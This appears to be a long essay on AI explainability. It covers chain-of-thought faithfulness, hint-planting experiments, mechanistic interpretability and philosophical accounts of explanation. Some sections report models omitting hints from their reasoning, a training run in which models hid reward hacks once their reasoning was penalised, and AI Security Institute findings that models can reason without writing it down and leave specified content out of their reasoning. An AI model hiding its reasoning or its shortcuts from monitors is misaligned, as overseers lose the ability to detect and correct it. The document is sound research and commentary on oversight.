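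Anthropic says that its tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that the tools may introduce artefacts. But the researchers also tested the last-digit path by interfering with it. The same component helped the model fill in the year of a journal article, and when they replaced it with a component for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model wrote 1998 instead of 1995. There is no comparable evidence that the model carries digits.

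This one sum shows that a self-report can be articulate, reasonable and consistent with the answer while misdescribing the mechanism. It doesn't show that every self-report is false, and a model trained differently might do better. The clerk should treat the model's reply as a suggestion about what to test. If it cites the short credit history, he can lengthen the history in the file and run the model again. The experiment would then support his explanation to the applicant, whether or not the model's reply had any connection with the cause.

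### When the working does some of the work

The model had already answered when it described carrying digits. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model reads this reasoning as it produces the next words. The reasoning can therefore be part of the mechanism, as written figures are part of how a person does long multiplication, but it can also have no effect on the answer. A page of reasoning gives the clerk words to relate to the file, and in that sense makes the lender's model comprehensible, even if the model would have produced the same score without it.

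Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn this distinction into a definition. They call the prompt $P$, the chain of thought $C$ and the answer $A$. In a faithful chain, the information that settles the answer flows from $P$ to $C$ to $A$. In an unfaithful one, some of it goes directly from $P$ to $A$. They state three requirements:

$$H(A \mid C) \text{ is low}, \qquad I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0, \qquad A \text{ depends causally on } C.$$

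The chain is sufficient if $H(A \mid C)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain, is low. It is complete if $I(P; A \mid C)$, how much more a reader of the chain would learn about the answer from the prompt, is close to zero. The causal requirement makes the chain necessary, so changing it would change the answer.

Suppose the lender's model writes that 20 months of credit history is too short and that it therefore refuses the loan. This reasoning is sufficient, because anyone who reads it can predict the decision. But it is incomplete if the model writes the same words about a file from another postcode and then makes a different decision. And if an engineer changes "20 months" to "85 months" in the reasoning, and the model still refuses the loan, citing too short a history, that part of the reasoning wasn't necessary. An auditor can estimate sufficiency and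 completeness from a large set of transcripts, but testing necessity requires an experiment like the engineer's.

Another of Anthropic's examples suggests that these requirements are not quite enough. The researchers asked the model to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had got the answer 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine directly. Tracing showed that it worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and writing that down as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to match. If the model then multiplied the 0.8 by 5, its chain was sufficient, complete and necessary, because the information passed through the written 0.8. Yet the chain presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation that the model had not done. To be faithful in the ordinary sense, a chain must also accurately show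 where its steps came from.

The same model's explanation was faithful on an easier problem, where its written solution needed the square root of 0.64 and the researchers found components inside the model representing the square root of 64. A single model's explanations can therefore vary in faithfulness between problems.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't trace a model's computation, so they test its explanations by adding something likely to influence its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask the same question with a hint pointing to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

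In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic set the pattern for later tests with a study that used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from an apparent authority, an earlier answer for the model to be consistent with, and information the model should not have had. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 25 per cent of the relevant cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

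Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions in science, law, medicine and other subjects. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Rates of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 are not typical of every model. The rates depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. They also varied with the kind of hint, and the rate was only 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

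Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is often hard. A chain of thought may mention a professor's opinion, claim to set it aside, and end with the professor's answer. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A difference of that size between two models may mean little, though the choice of method could hardly explain the gap between 40 and 90 per cent. Young also cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A model's acknowledgement of suspicious hints may therefore be weak evidence that it would acknowledge ordinary influences, such as a postcode in a loan file.

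Asking the model directly may be the solution. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 leading models in December 2025 with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in their working in 20.7 per cent of trials. This figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, so it isn't comparable with the 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. But when Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said they had in 99.4 per cent of cases.

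Mehta's conclusion that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them doesn't follow from the evidence. The hint was still in the conversation, and the follow-up question named the kinds of thing to look for, so a model could have found the hint by processing the question again. Another of Mehta's tests makes the 99.4 per cent less impressive. Models instructed to look for hints and report them did so every time in the main experiment, but they also reported hints in 68.2 per cent of control trials that contained none. The instruction also lowered their accuracy by 15.9 points.

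People also fail to mention things that influenced their answers. Nisbett and Wilson had students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", which made them about twice as likely to give certain answers later, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Hardly anyone mentioned the pairs when explaining an answer. A direct question can produce more admissions without making them more accurate. When asked about the pairs, about a third of the students said they had probably had an effect, but for some answers nobody reported an effect, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably influenced.

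Hint experiments also test only for influences that researchers have thought to plant. Jia and colleagues wanted measures that would work without hints, and checked them on two models. According to four AI judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged influential hints in 89.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent. Measures based on uncertainty and gradients ranked the two models in the same order, but one based on hiding the working from the model as it answered reversed them. This is weak evidence for the measures that matched the judges' ranking, since a measure that ranked models at random would put two in the right order half the time.

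### Penalising what the working reveals

If a model's written reasoning sometimes reveals bad behaviour, developers may be tempted to train the model not to write such things. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected a model's written reasoning. Such a shortcut, often called a reward hack, lets a model earn a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might write code that just looks up the expected results of the tests.

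According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent during training, as measured by the frequency of words associated with them. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

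If the 26 per cent is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the beginning there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention in its working rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by how often it discussed shortcuts in its working would have thought its behaviour was improving while it was getting worse. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, though more briefly.

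This was one small run, and it did not produce a released model. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and in that run the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. So the penalty probably caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

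Jia and colleagues tried to make a model's working more revealing without rewarding or punishing its wording. Training adjusts a model's weights to strengthen whatever led to a good answer, including direct connections from the prompt to the answer. In one of their methods, the model runs as usual, but training does not strengthen those direct connections. This favours solutions that pass through the working. On arithmetic questions with hints and on faulty programs that the models could cheat on, their methods made shortcuts more visible in the working. Their largest model had 12 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, so it is uncertain how well the methods would work on the most capable systems.

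### Reasoning that nobody writes down

Many researchers reply that a chain of thought can be useful without being complete. Young cites Bowen Baker and colleagues, who distinguish a chain that perfectly mirrors the computation from one that tends to reveal unsafe behaviour. The second is far easier to achieve and may be all a safety team needs. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, also by Young and from 2026, attributes a similar view to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It supports this view with evidence that chains of thought often contain hints that the answers leave out.

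The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls this broader property monitorability, and defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. A single suspicious sentence can be enough for a monitor. If the lender's model writes "this postcode usually means trouble", an auditor has a good reason to investigate, however much else the model left out. The applicant needs more, because an account that omits the main reason she was refused does not explain the decision.

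A model's written reasoning is somewhat more trustworthy on difficult problems. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, its answer must depend partly on those steps. Hints are a poor test of this, because a model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out. The argument is sound, but it applies to fewer problems as models get better at solving them without writing.

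Models are quickly getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. This ability may be a by-product of making models more capable in general, in which case it could keep growing even if no developer aims for it.

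The clerk might need only a few minutes to assess a loan file. Times for competition mathematics don't carry over directly to loan files, but it would be unwise to assume that a leading model needs a page of written reasoning to score one. The page might still describe the true reasons for the score, but we couldn't believe it on the grounds that the model needed it to reach the score.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how often models leave things out in normal use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,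 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

### Working that the provider withholds

A user can learn from a chain of thought only if she can read it. Many models produce the chain of thought separately from the answer, and the company that runs the model decides how much of it to show. Young compared chains of thought with answers in 10,506 cases where 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint. Young searched both texts for keywords, such as "professor" when the hint cited one.

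| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working and answer | 32.4% |
| Working only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who could read both the working and the answer would have found a trace of the hint in about 88 per cent of cases, and someone with only the answer in about 33 per cent. The first figure may be too high, because Young's keywords include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could easily turn up in thousands of words of working for unrelated reasons. But the gap is sometimes too large for that to matter much. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate of acknowledgement in Young's other study, which judged the whole chain, yet in 92.5 per cent of these cases its working contained the keywords and its answer did not.

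Those models are open-weight, so anyone who runs them can read their working. The next table shows what seven providers disclosed in March 2026, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026). The middle column covers software developers, who use a programming interface, and the last covers people who use the provider's own app.

| Provider and example model | Shown to developers | Shown in the app |
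|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Summary | Summary |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Full working | Summary |
| xAI, Grok 3 and 4 | Nothing | Summary |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Full working | Full working |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 and 3.5 | Full working | Full working |
| Mistral, Magistral | Full working | Full working |

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may have different arrangements. The entry for Anthropic's developers is also doubtful, because Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* that Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, gave users only a summary of the full text.

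Wang and colleagues attribute the secrecy partly to commercial interests, because competitors could use a model's full reasoning to copy its behaviour. They also mention that raw reasoning is long and noisy, with many abandoned attempts, and may confuse users more than it helps them. Several of the nine experienced users whom Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed found long chains repetitive or hard to follow, which gives the second reason some support. But a provider could address that complaint by showing a summary and offering the full text to anyone who wants it, so only the commercial reason requires keeping the text secret.

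A model's written reasoning may misrepresent its computation, and a summary may then misrepresent that reasoning. Only the second problem involves concealment, because the provider has the full text and could publish it. If the lender's model used the applicant's postcode without writing anything about it, publishing the full text would not reveal that.

Customers still pay for the hidden text. Wang and colleagues reproduce one request to an OpenAI model in which 2,624 of the 2,950 billed units of output were hidden reasoning. To help customers check such bills, they built a tool that estimates the amount of hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. In one test on mathematics problems, its estimate was within 33 per cent of the true figure about 64 per cent of the time. The tool can't recover the content of the reasoning.

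## Why full access does not by itself yield an explanation

Suppose the lender switches to an open-weight language model, shows its full working, and gives an outside engineer the weights, the training data and the applicant's file. He can run the file again and print every multiplication that led to her score of 541. If the model has 671 billion weights, as DeepSeek-R1 does, reading them at one per second would take him about 21,000 years. He would have seen the whole mechanism, but he probably still couldn't tell the applicant why she scored 541.

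### Opacity of inference and of training

The philosopher Anders Søgaard distinguishes two things such an engineer may be unable to work out. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque if they can't say how, in general, its weights resulted from its training data. The applicant might want to know what in her file led to 541, or which past borrowers' records led the network to mark down files like hers.

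To find out where opacity comes from, Søgaard takes a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of questions), adds one property of neural networks, and asks whether people can still read the result. A small tree stays readable if its rules are nonlinear, or if one question is about a combination of inputs, such as momentum, which combines mass and velocity. People can't read a tree with a million nested questions, so size is enough to make a model inference-opaque.

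Training-opacity arises instead because networks learn from small batches of data in a random order, and the order can affect the final weights. Even a network with two weights can be training-opaque. Anyone could follow how it uses the weights, but not how it came to have them, because thousands of examples have adjusted each one and another order might have produced different values.

Besides its size, a real language model is hard to explain because a single weight may have no clear meaning of its own, as in Laura's network. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how often people can understand single weights in language models. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then checked the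 rule on new text. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model, only 0.4 per cent of the weights they sampled had a rule that held reliably. In a model with about 99 per cent of its weights forced to zero, 15 per cent of the remaining ones did.

These rules describe when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so even the 15 per cent are only partly understood. A weight without a short rule may still do something definite in combination with others. But even with 21,000 years, the engineer can't expect to understand an ordinary network by reading its weights one at a time.

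### Finding parts and testing them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find larger parts that people can understand and to work out what algorithm they carry out. Researchers choose a behaviour, look for a circuit (a group of units and connections that might produce it), and form a hypothesis about what each part does. They may then ablate a part (replace its activation with zero or its usual average) or patch it (give it the activation it had on a different input). If the hypothesis is right, the output should change as they predicted. Anthropic's researchers ran this kind of test when they swapped the last-digit component in the addition example.

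Full access makes these experiments possible, but a badly chosen one can mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had a small model pick a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But the answer hardly changed when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the activations they had on questions about other countries. They were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any of the questions. The zeroing result alone could be misread as evidence that they held the model's knowledge of the capital.

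### A circuit for closing quotation marks

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give an unusually complete account of a circuit. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. In Python, a piece of text can start with a single or a double quotation mark, and it must end with the same kind. One of their models chooses the closing mark with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections:

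1. In the first layer, one unit becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. It detects that there is a mark.
2. Another unit in that layer becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. It records the type.
3. In a later layer, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the current position.
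4. The copied number makes the matching closing mark more probable.

The third step depends on simple arithmetic. At each earlier position $i$, the head has a key $k_i$ (here, the detector) and a value $v_i$ (here, the type). It also has a query $q$ at the current position. Leaving out a scaling constant, it calculates

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q k_j}}.$$

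Suppose, with invented numbers, that $q$ is 8 and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other positions. The opening mark then gets a share of $e^8/(e^8 + 9)$, or about 99.7 per cent, so the output is almost exactly the value stored there, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

When Gao and colleagues fixed every node outside one of their circuits at its average activation, the model could still do the task. Performance collapsed when they instead fixed the nodes in the circuit and left the rest alone. Because they used averages and not zeros, the result can't be due only to the loss of a constant signal, as in Yavuz's experiment.

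The researchers also used another circuit to predict a mistake they had not yet seen the model make. The model had to close a list with one bracket or two, and its circuit measured nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, but in 40 pieces they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, although nobody had traced their circuits.

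This is good evidence, much stronger than a plausible story about the weights. But the researchers chose the three behaviours they interpreted by hand because these seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. They are confident about the quotation-mark circuit only for the task they studied, and some of its nodes also respond to other things in other contexts. Their method requires training a new model, which is very inefficient, and they think such models will probably never match the most capable ones. In dense models of similar quality, the smallest circuits they found for the same tasks were about 16 times larger. Nobody has produced a comparable account of how a large language model scores a loan file.

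### Networks as organisms

If programmers design only the training procedure, a trained network is in some ways more like something grown than something built. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should therefore study complex networks as biologists study organisms. They recommend breaking a capacity down into simpler ones (decomposition), finding the parts responsible for each (localization), and building the system up again from what they learn (recomposition). They object to a "divide-and-conquer" approach, in which people pick a method such as LIME for each question. Many separate answers may never combine into an account of how the system works.

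Their best example is CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Researchers found that sticking a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. A map of the most influential parts of the picture would highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Inside the network, the researchers found units that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and predicts that other labels will cause similar ones. An airport weapons scanner could have the same weakness, and ordinary testing might not reveal it.

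The hand-built curve detectors described earlier are an example of recomposition. Kästner and Crook add that the researchers had to rule out the possibility that the units responded to a few familiar curved objects rather than to curves in general. The researchers did this by testing the units on artificial curves of different colours and fills, and the units responded to all of them.

Critics may reply that networks with hundreds of billions of weights are too complicated to explain this way, or that biologists don't yet understand the brain either. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers need to find patterns, which often recur, rather than account for every weight. They also point out that a neuroscientist can't record every cell in a brain or repeat an experiment exactly, while someone with full access to a network can do both. Full access makes experiments easier to run, but researchers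 still have to work out which of the countless possible experiments to try.

Rabiza defends a similar programme and stresses that mechanisms have levels. A developer may need to know which units to change, while the applicant may need only a summary of what those units do together. Researchers can also choose how finely to divide a network. In one study Rabiza discusses, Anthropic's researchers re-described a layer of 512 neurons as more than 4,000 "features", patterns of activity that respond to things such as legal language or Hebrew text. Using more features gave them a finer description. Rabiza admits that some patterns in a network may not correspond to any concept people have, so a correct mechanistic account could still be little use to the applicant.

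### Many circuits for one behaviour

If researchers can divide a network in several ways, they may also find several explanations for the same output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for all of them in a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and had learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1.

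The researchers first tried removing every possible combination of parts and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND (both inputs are 1) and OR (at least one is). On average, about 536 readings fitted a circuit's activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two possible algorithms for XOR and changed units' activations to find ones that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

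Two researchers can interpret the same unit differently. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. A researcher who counts anything above 0.25 as "on" will call the unit an OR gate, while one who sets the threshold at 0.75 will call it an AND gate.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations the circuit search found rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger systems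 should show why.

Work in 2026 examined the question in real language models, with mixed results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words to find some circuits and rare words to find others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search method had picked different samples of a single mechanism.

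Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found less agreement. He analysed how the model GPT-2 small identifies who receives something in a sentence, repeating the analysis with thousands of combinations of settings that a competent analyst could defend. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a statement for a regulator, and the statements differed in 73 per cent of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers of the network, and the next most common to late layers.

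The circuits didn't seem to be interchangeable, since knowing whether one got an example right barely helped predict whether another would. But the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so some of the disagreement is between poor explanations. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only what they implied about early, middle or late layers, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed. He studied one model and one task, and so far his results and those of Makou and colleagues could both be right about the cases they examined.

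Mahale proposes a test for whether such a statement is fit to give to a regulator. The analyst lists all the defensible settings, runs them, and reports what share support the most common statement. A regulator might require 80 or 95 per cent, and here the share was 41 per cent. The test can expose an analyst who reports only one convenient setting, but a statement can pass it and still be false. In Mahale's own data, all the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, and so did random collections of connections of that size.

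*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating the analysis on a randomised network for comparison. This would catch some of these cases, because interpretation methods can find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparently meaningful brain activity. If several explanations still fit equally well after the comparison, the paper recommends reporting all of them rather than choosing one arbitrarily.

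### Which disagreements matter

Some philosophers would expect there to be many explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the idea that there is one true way to divide a network, and points out that biologists describe mechanisms at several levels without treating the lowest as the most real. "The short credit history lowered the score" and "these units reduced the output" can both be true of the applicant's file, and having both descriptions is better than having one.

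This doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. But some of the conflicts they found are less serious than they look. The unit that is both an OR gate and an AND gate has one set of activations, and each label leaves out part of it. A researcher who reports the activations can accept both labels as rough descriptions, but she can't say that the unit is only an AND gate.

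Other conflicts arise because different parts of a network can have the same effect. Yavuz asked three models questions with two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. He patched 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the first step alone, and the models then usually preferred "France" to "Paris". He tested all 4,096 combinations of these neurons. In 17 of 28 questions where patching all 12 changed the preferred answer, two combinations with no neurons in common could each change it alone. A researcher who found one of these combinations would be right that patching it changes the answer, but wrong to conclude that only those neurons can change it. Such cases were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

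Some disagreements remain even after we account for levels and spare parts. In the earlier example, two imaginary networks gave every applicant the same score, but only one estimated ethnic group from names and postcodes along the way. Suppose an engineer with full access to a lender's network finds ten circuits that pass all his tests, and five of them include such an estimate. He shouldn't tell a regulator that the network estimates ethnicity, or that it doesn't. He needs an experiment for which the two groups of circuits imply different results, such as changing the supposed estimate while leaving the name and postcode alone. If he can't find one, he can still report what all ten circuits have in common.

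When several accounts of a network survive testing, researchers can't claim that one of them is the only correct account. They can still give explanations, because many useful claims are true on every surviving account. For example, if changing a unit changes the applicant's score, it does so however researchers label the unit. The more researchers claim about what the parts represent, the more alternatives they have to rule out.

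### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford give ten reasons to doubt the common assumption that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Some of these reasons concern the limits of what people can learn from access. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, for example, its engineers had complete access to the system and still couldn't say exactly where the problem lay. An organisation can also hide something by disclosing too much, as when it answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. A lender that sent the applicant its model's 671 billion weights would be hiding information in much the same way.

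Their other reasons concern power. Disclosure may achieve nothing if nobody can act on it, or if the organisation doesn't mind the embarrassment. The applicant might receive a perfect explanation of her score and still be unable to make the lender reconsider. Ananny and Crawford also think that people should examine the institutions and people around the software as well as the software itself. The clerk's refusal depended on the cut-off of 600, which is the lender's policy and is not in the network. In the earlier example of the wrong account date, the credit bureau was at fault.

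Ananny and Crawford support their view with a theory that truth comes from relations among people and things, not from facts inside the machine. Their practical points don't depend on this theory. Even if it is a fact about the machine that a certain unit lowered the applicant's score, publishing the weights might neither reveal that fact to her nor help her get the loan.

The clerk could establish that credit history mattered without seeing inside the network. Finding out whether the network estimates ethnicity while computing a score usually requires intervening on its internal parts. The engineer can do this because, unlike the clerk, he has the weights. But until he has found the relevant parts, changed them and ruled out the main alternatives, he knows no more than the clerk about why the applicant scored 541.

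## Whether the person receiving the explanation must see the mechanism

Suppose the engineer does this work and writes to the applicant that with four more years of history she would have scored 610 instead of 541. She has never seen the network and couldn't read it if she had. According to the strong explainee condition, his letter doesn't explain her score to her, however good his evidence is. The argument for this verdict has three premises:

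1. An explanation aims at the explainee's understanding.
2. She understands only if she has the means to check what the explainer tells her.
3. She can check it only if she can see the mechanism.

Few people would dispute premise 1. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines explaining something as communicating information that enables an audience to reach a "justified understanding" of it, which makes premise 2 look plausible too. Feeling that one understands is not enough, since followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, feel that they understand politics. If the applicant believes the engineer's letter only because it sounds sensible, she would also have believed a false letter that sounded sensible.

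Lazar adds that justified understanding depends on the audience's goals and abilities, and that an explanation that satisfies an expert may be incomprehensible to anyone else. This is a problem for premise 3, because the applicant can't check the letter by looking at weights she doesn't understand.

### Explaining without opening up

People explain their decisions to each other every day without showing what happened in their brains. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) builds her case on this fact. She draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that people in communication form their own thoughts in response to what the other says, rather than receiving the other's thoughts. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she turned down a job because the journey would have taken two hours a day. The friend can object that the firm lets people work from home, though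 he has learned nothing about what happened in her brain.

For Esposito, an explanation is a reformulation that gives the other person something further to work with. It succeeds if that person "understands enough to respond, object, elaborate". She treats transparency as a passive property of some systems, and explainability as something a system does when it answers a user's requests. An opaque machine can therefore be explainable, and she accepts that its explanations may differ from the processes that produced its outputs.

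The last step goes too far. When the clerk reads out "insufficient credit history", the applicant can object that she opened her first account seven years ago, so the phrase seems to pass Esposito's test. But if a program picked the phrase at random, the length of her history may have made no difference to her score, and correcting it may not help her. Esposito also wants explanations to give users some control over the machine and to let them contest what it has done. For that, an explanation has to name something the result depended on, so that a correct objection bears on the result.

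With this repair, her argument still defeats premise 3. The applicant could ask the lender to run her file again with a longer credit history. If the score came back as 610, she would have checked the main claim in the engineer's letter without seeing any part of the network.

### Patients, clerks and regulators

Many people can't run even that test, yet they seem to receive explanations. When a doctor gives a patient the reasons for her diagnosis, the patient usually can't check the reasoning. Other doctors can, as Doran and colleagues note in comparing AI systems with doctors, because they know enough to judge whether the doctor weighed each piece of evidence reasonably. The patient has reason to believe her doctor partly because others could catch the doctor's mistakes, so premise 2 is too strong if it requires every explainee to check the reasoning herself.

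Doran and colleagues also allow the doctor to leave out worrying details that don't affect the treatment, and even to work with the patient's own ideas about the illness when these are incomplete and not entirely accurate. Leaving out details is often harmless, but building on a false belief is riskier, and both are acceptable only if the doctor wants what the patient wants. A lender whose interests conflict with the applicant's could claim to be sparing her worry while hiding that her postcode affected its decision.

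The doctor's two audiences also want to know different things. Carlos Zednik develops this point in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, using a list of six roles that Tomsett and colleagues drew up in 2018 and illustrated with a loan-assessment system. The first two columns of the table follow their list, and the third applies it to the lender's network.

| Role | Who has it | A fact that might help |
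|---|---|---|
| Operator | The clerk who enters the file | "Income" means yearly income before tax |
| Executor | Whoever decides on the basis of the score | How often people who score 541 default |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | A longer credit history would have raised her score |
| Data-subject | A past borrower whose records trained the network | The software firm used his records |
| Creator | The firm's engineer | Which units carry the effect of credit history |
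| Examiner | A regulator | Whether changing only the postcode changes any scores |

Only the engineer's fact is about the network's internal parts. Zednik holds that many kinds of explanation of the same system are equally legitimate, though not equally useful to a given person, and that for many people the weights are the wrong thing to cite. A regulator may sometimes need the engineer's kind of fact too, for example to check whether a network estimates ethnicity. This doesn't imply that the applicant, who asked about her own score, needs it as well.

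### A double standard

In 2019 Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We expect a loan officer to give a reason in a sentence or two, not to describe the processes in her brain, and her reason may not be the real one. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven, dishevelled one. The checker would probably not mention this. He might not even know it, since people in Nisbett and Wilson's survey seemed unaware that they were choosing stockings by position.

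In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the double standard argument, which concludes that the concern that opaque AI systems should be more transparent is mistaken. Its first premise is that these systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. Its second is that, if they are, the concern is mistaken. The second premise is doubtful. If loan officers often misreport their reasons, that might be a reason to ask more of them, for example that they record their reasons before they learn the applicant's name.

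Hill's version is also blunter than the original. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation and say they want more transparency. They object to the demand to see a system's "innards", because the reasons people need for challenging an official decision are usually short and practical. Their version is a good argument against premise 3, and it doesn't excuse a lender from telling the applicant what her score depended on.

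People seem to apply a double standard to human and algorithmic decisions. On the British Psychological Society's website, Emma Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who attribute it to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. If they are right, our comfort with human explanations is a poor guide to how good those explanations are. But some double standards may be justified. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people in two kinds of situation.

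A loan officer's word might deserve more trust than a program's for at least two reasons. First, she and the applicant share a way of life, including knowing what it is to owe money or to move house. The applicant therefore has some sense of which reasons would sway her and can ask sharp questions about them. But a network may rely on a combination of facts that no human would think of. Second, the officer is accountable, since a manager can question her and dismiss her for lying.

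Both reasons depend more on who explains the decision than on who made it. The engineer's letter has some of the same support, because he can be identified and has a reputation, and another engineer could repeat his experiments. A sentence that the network's own software displays has that support only if someone is accountable for its accuracy.

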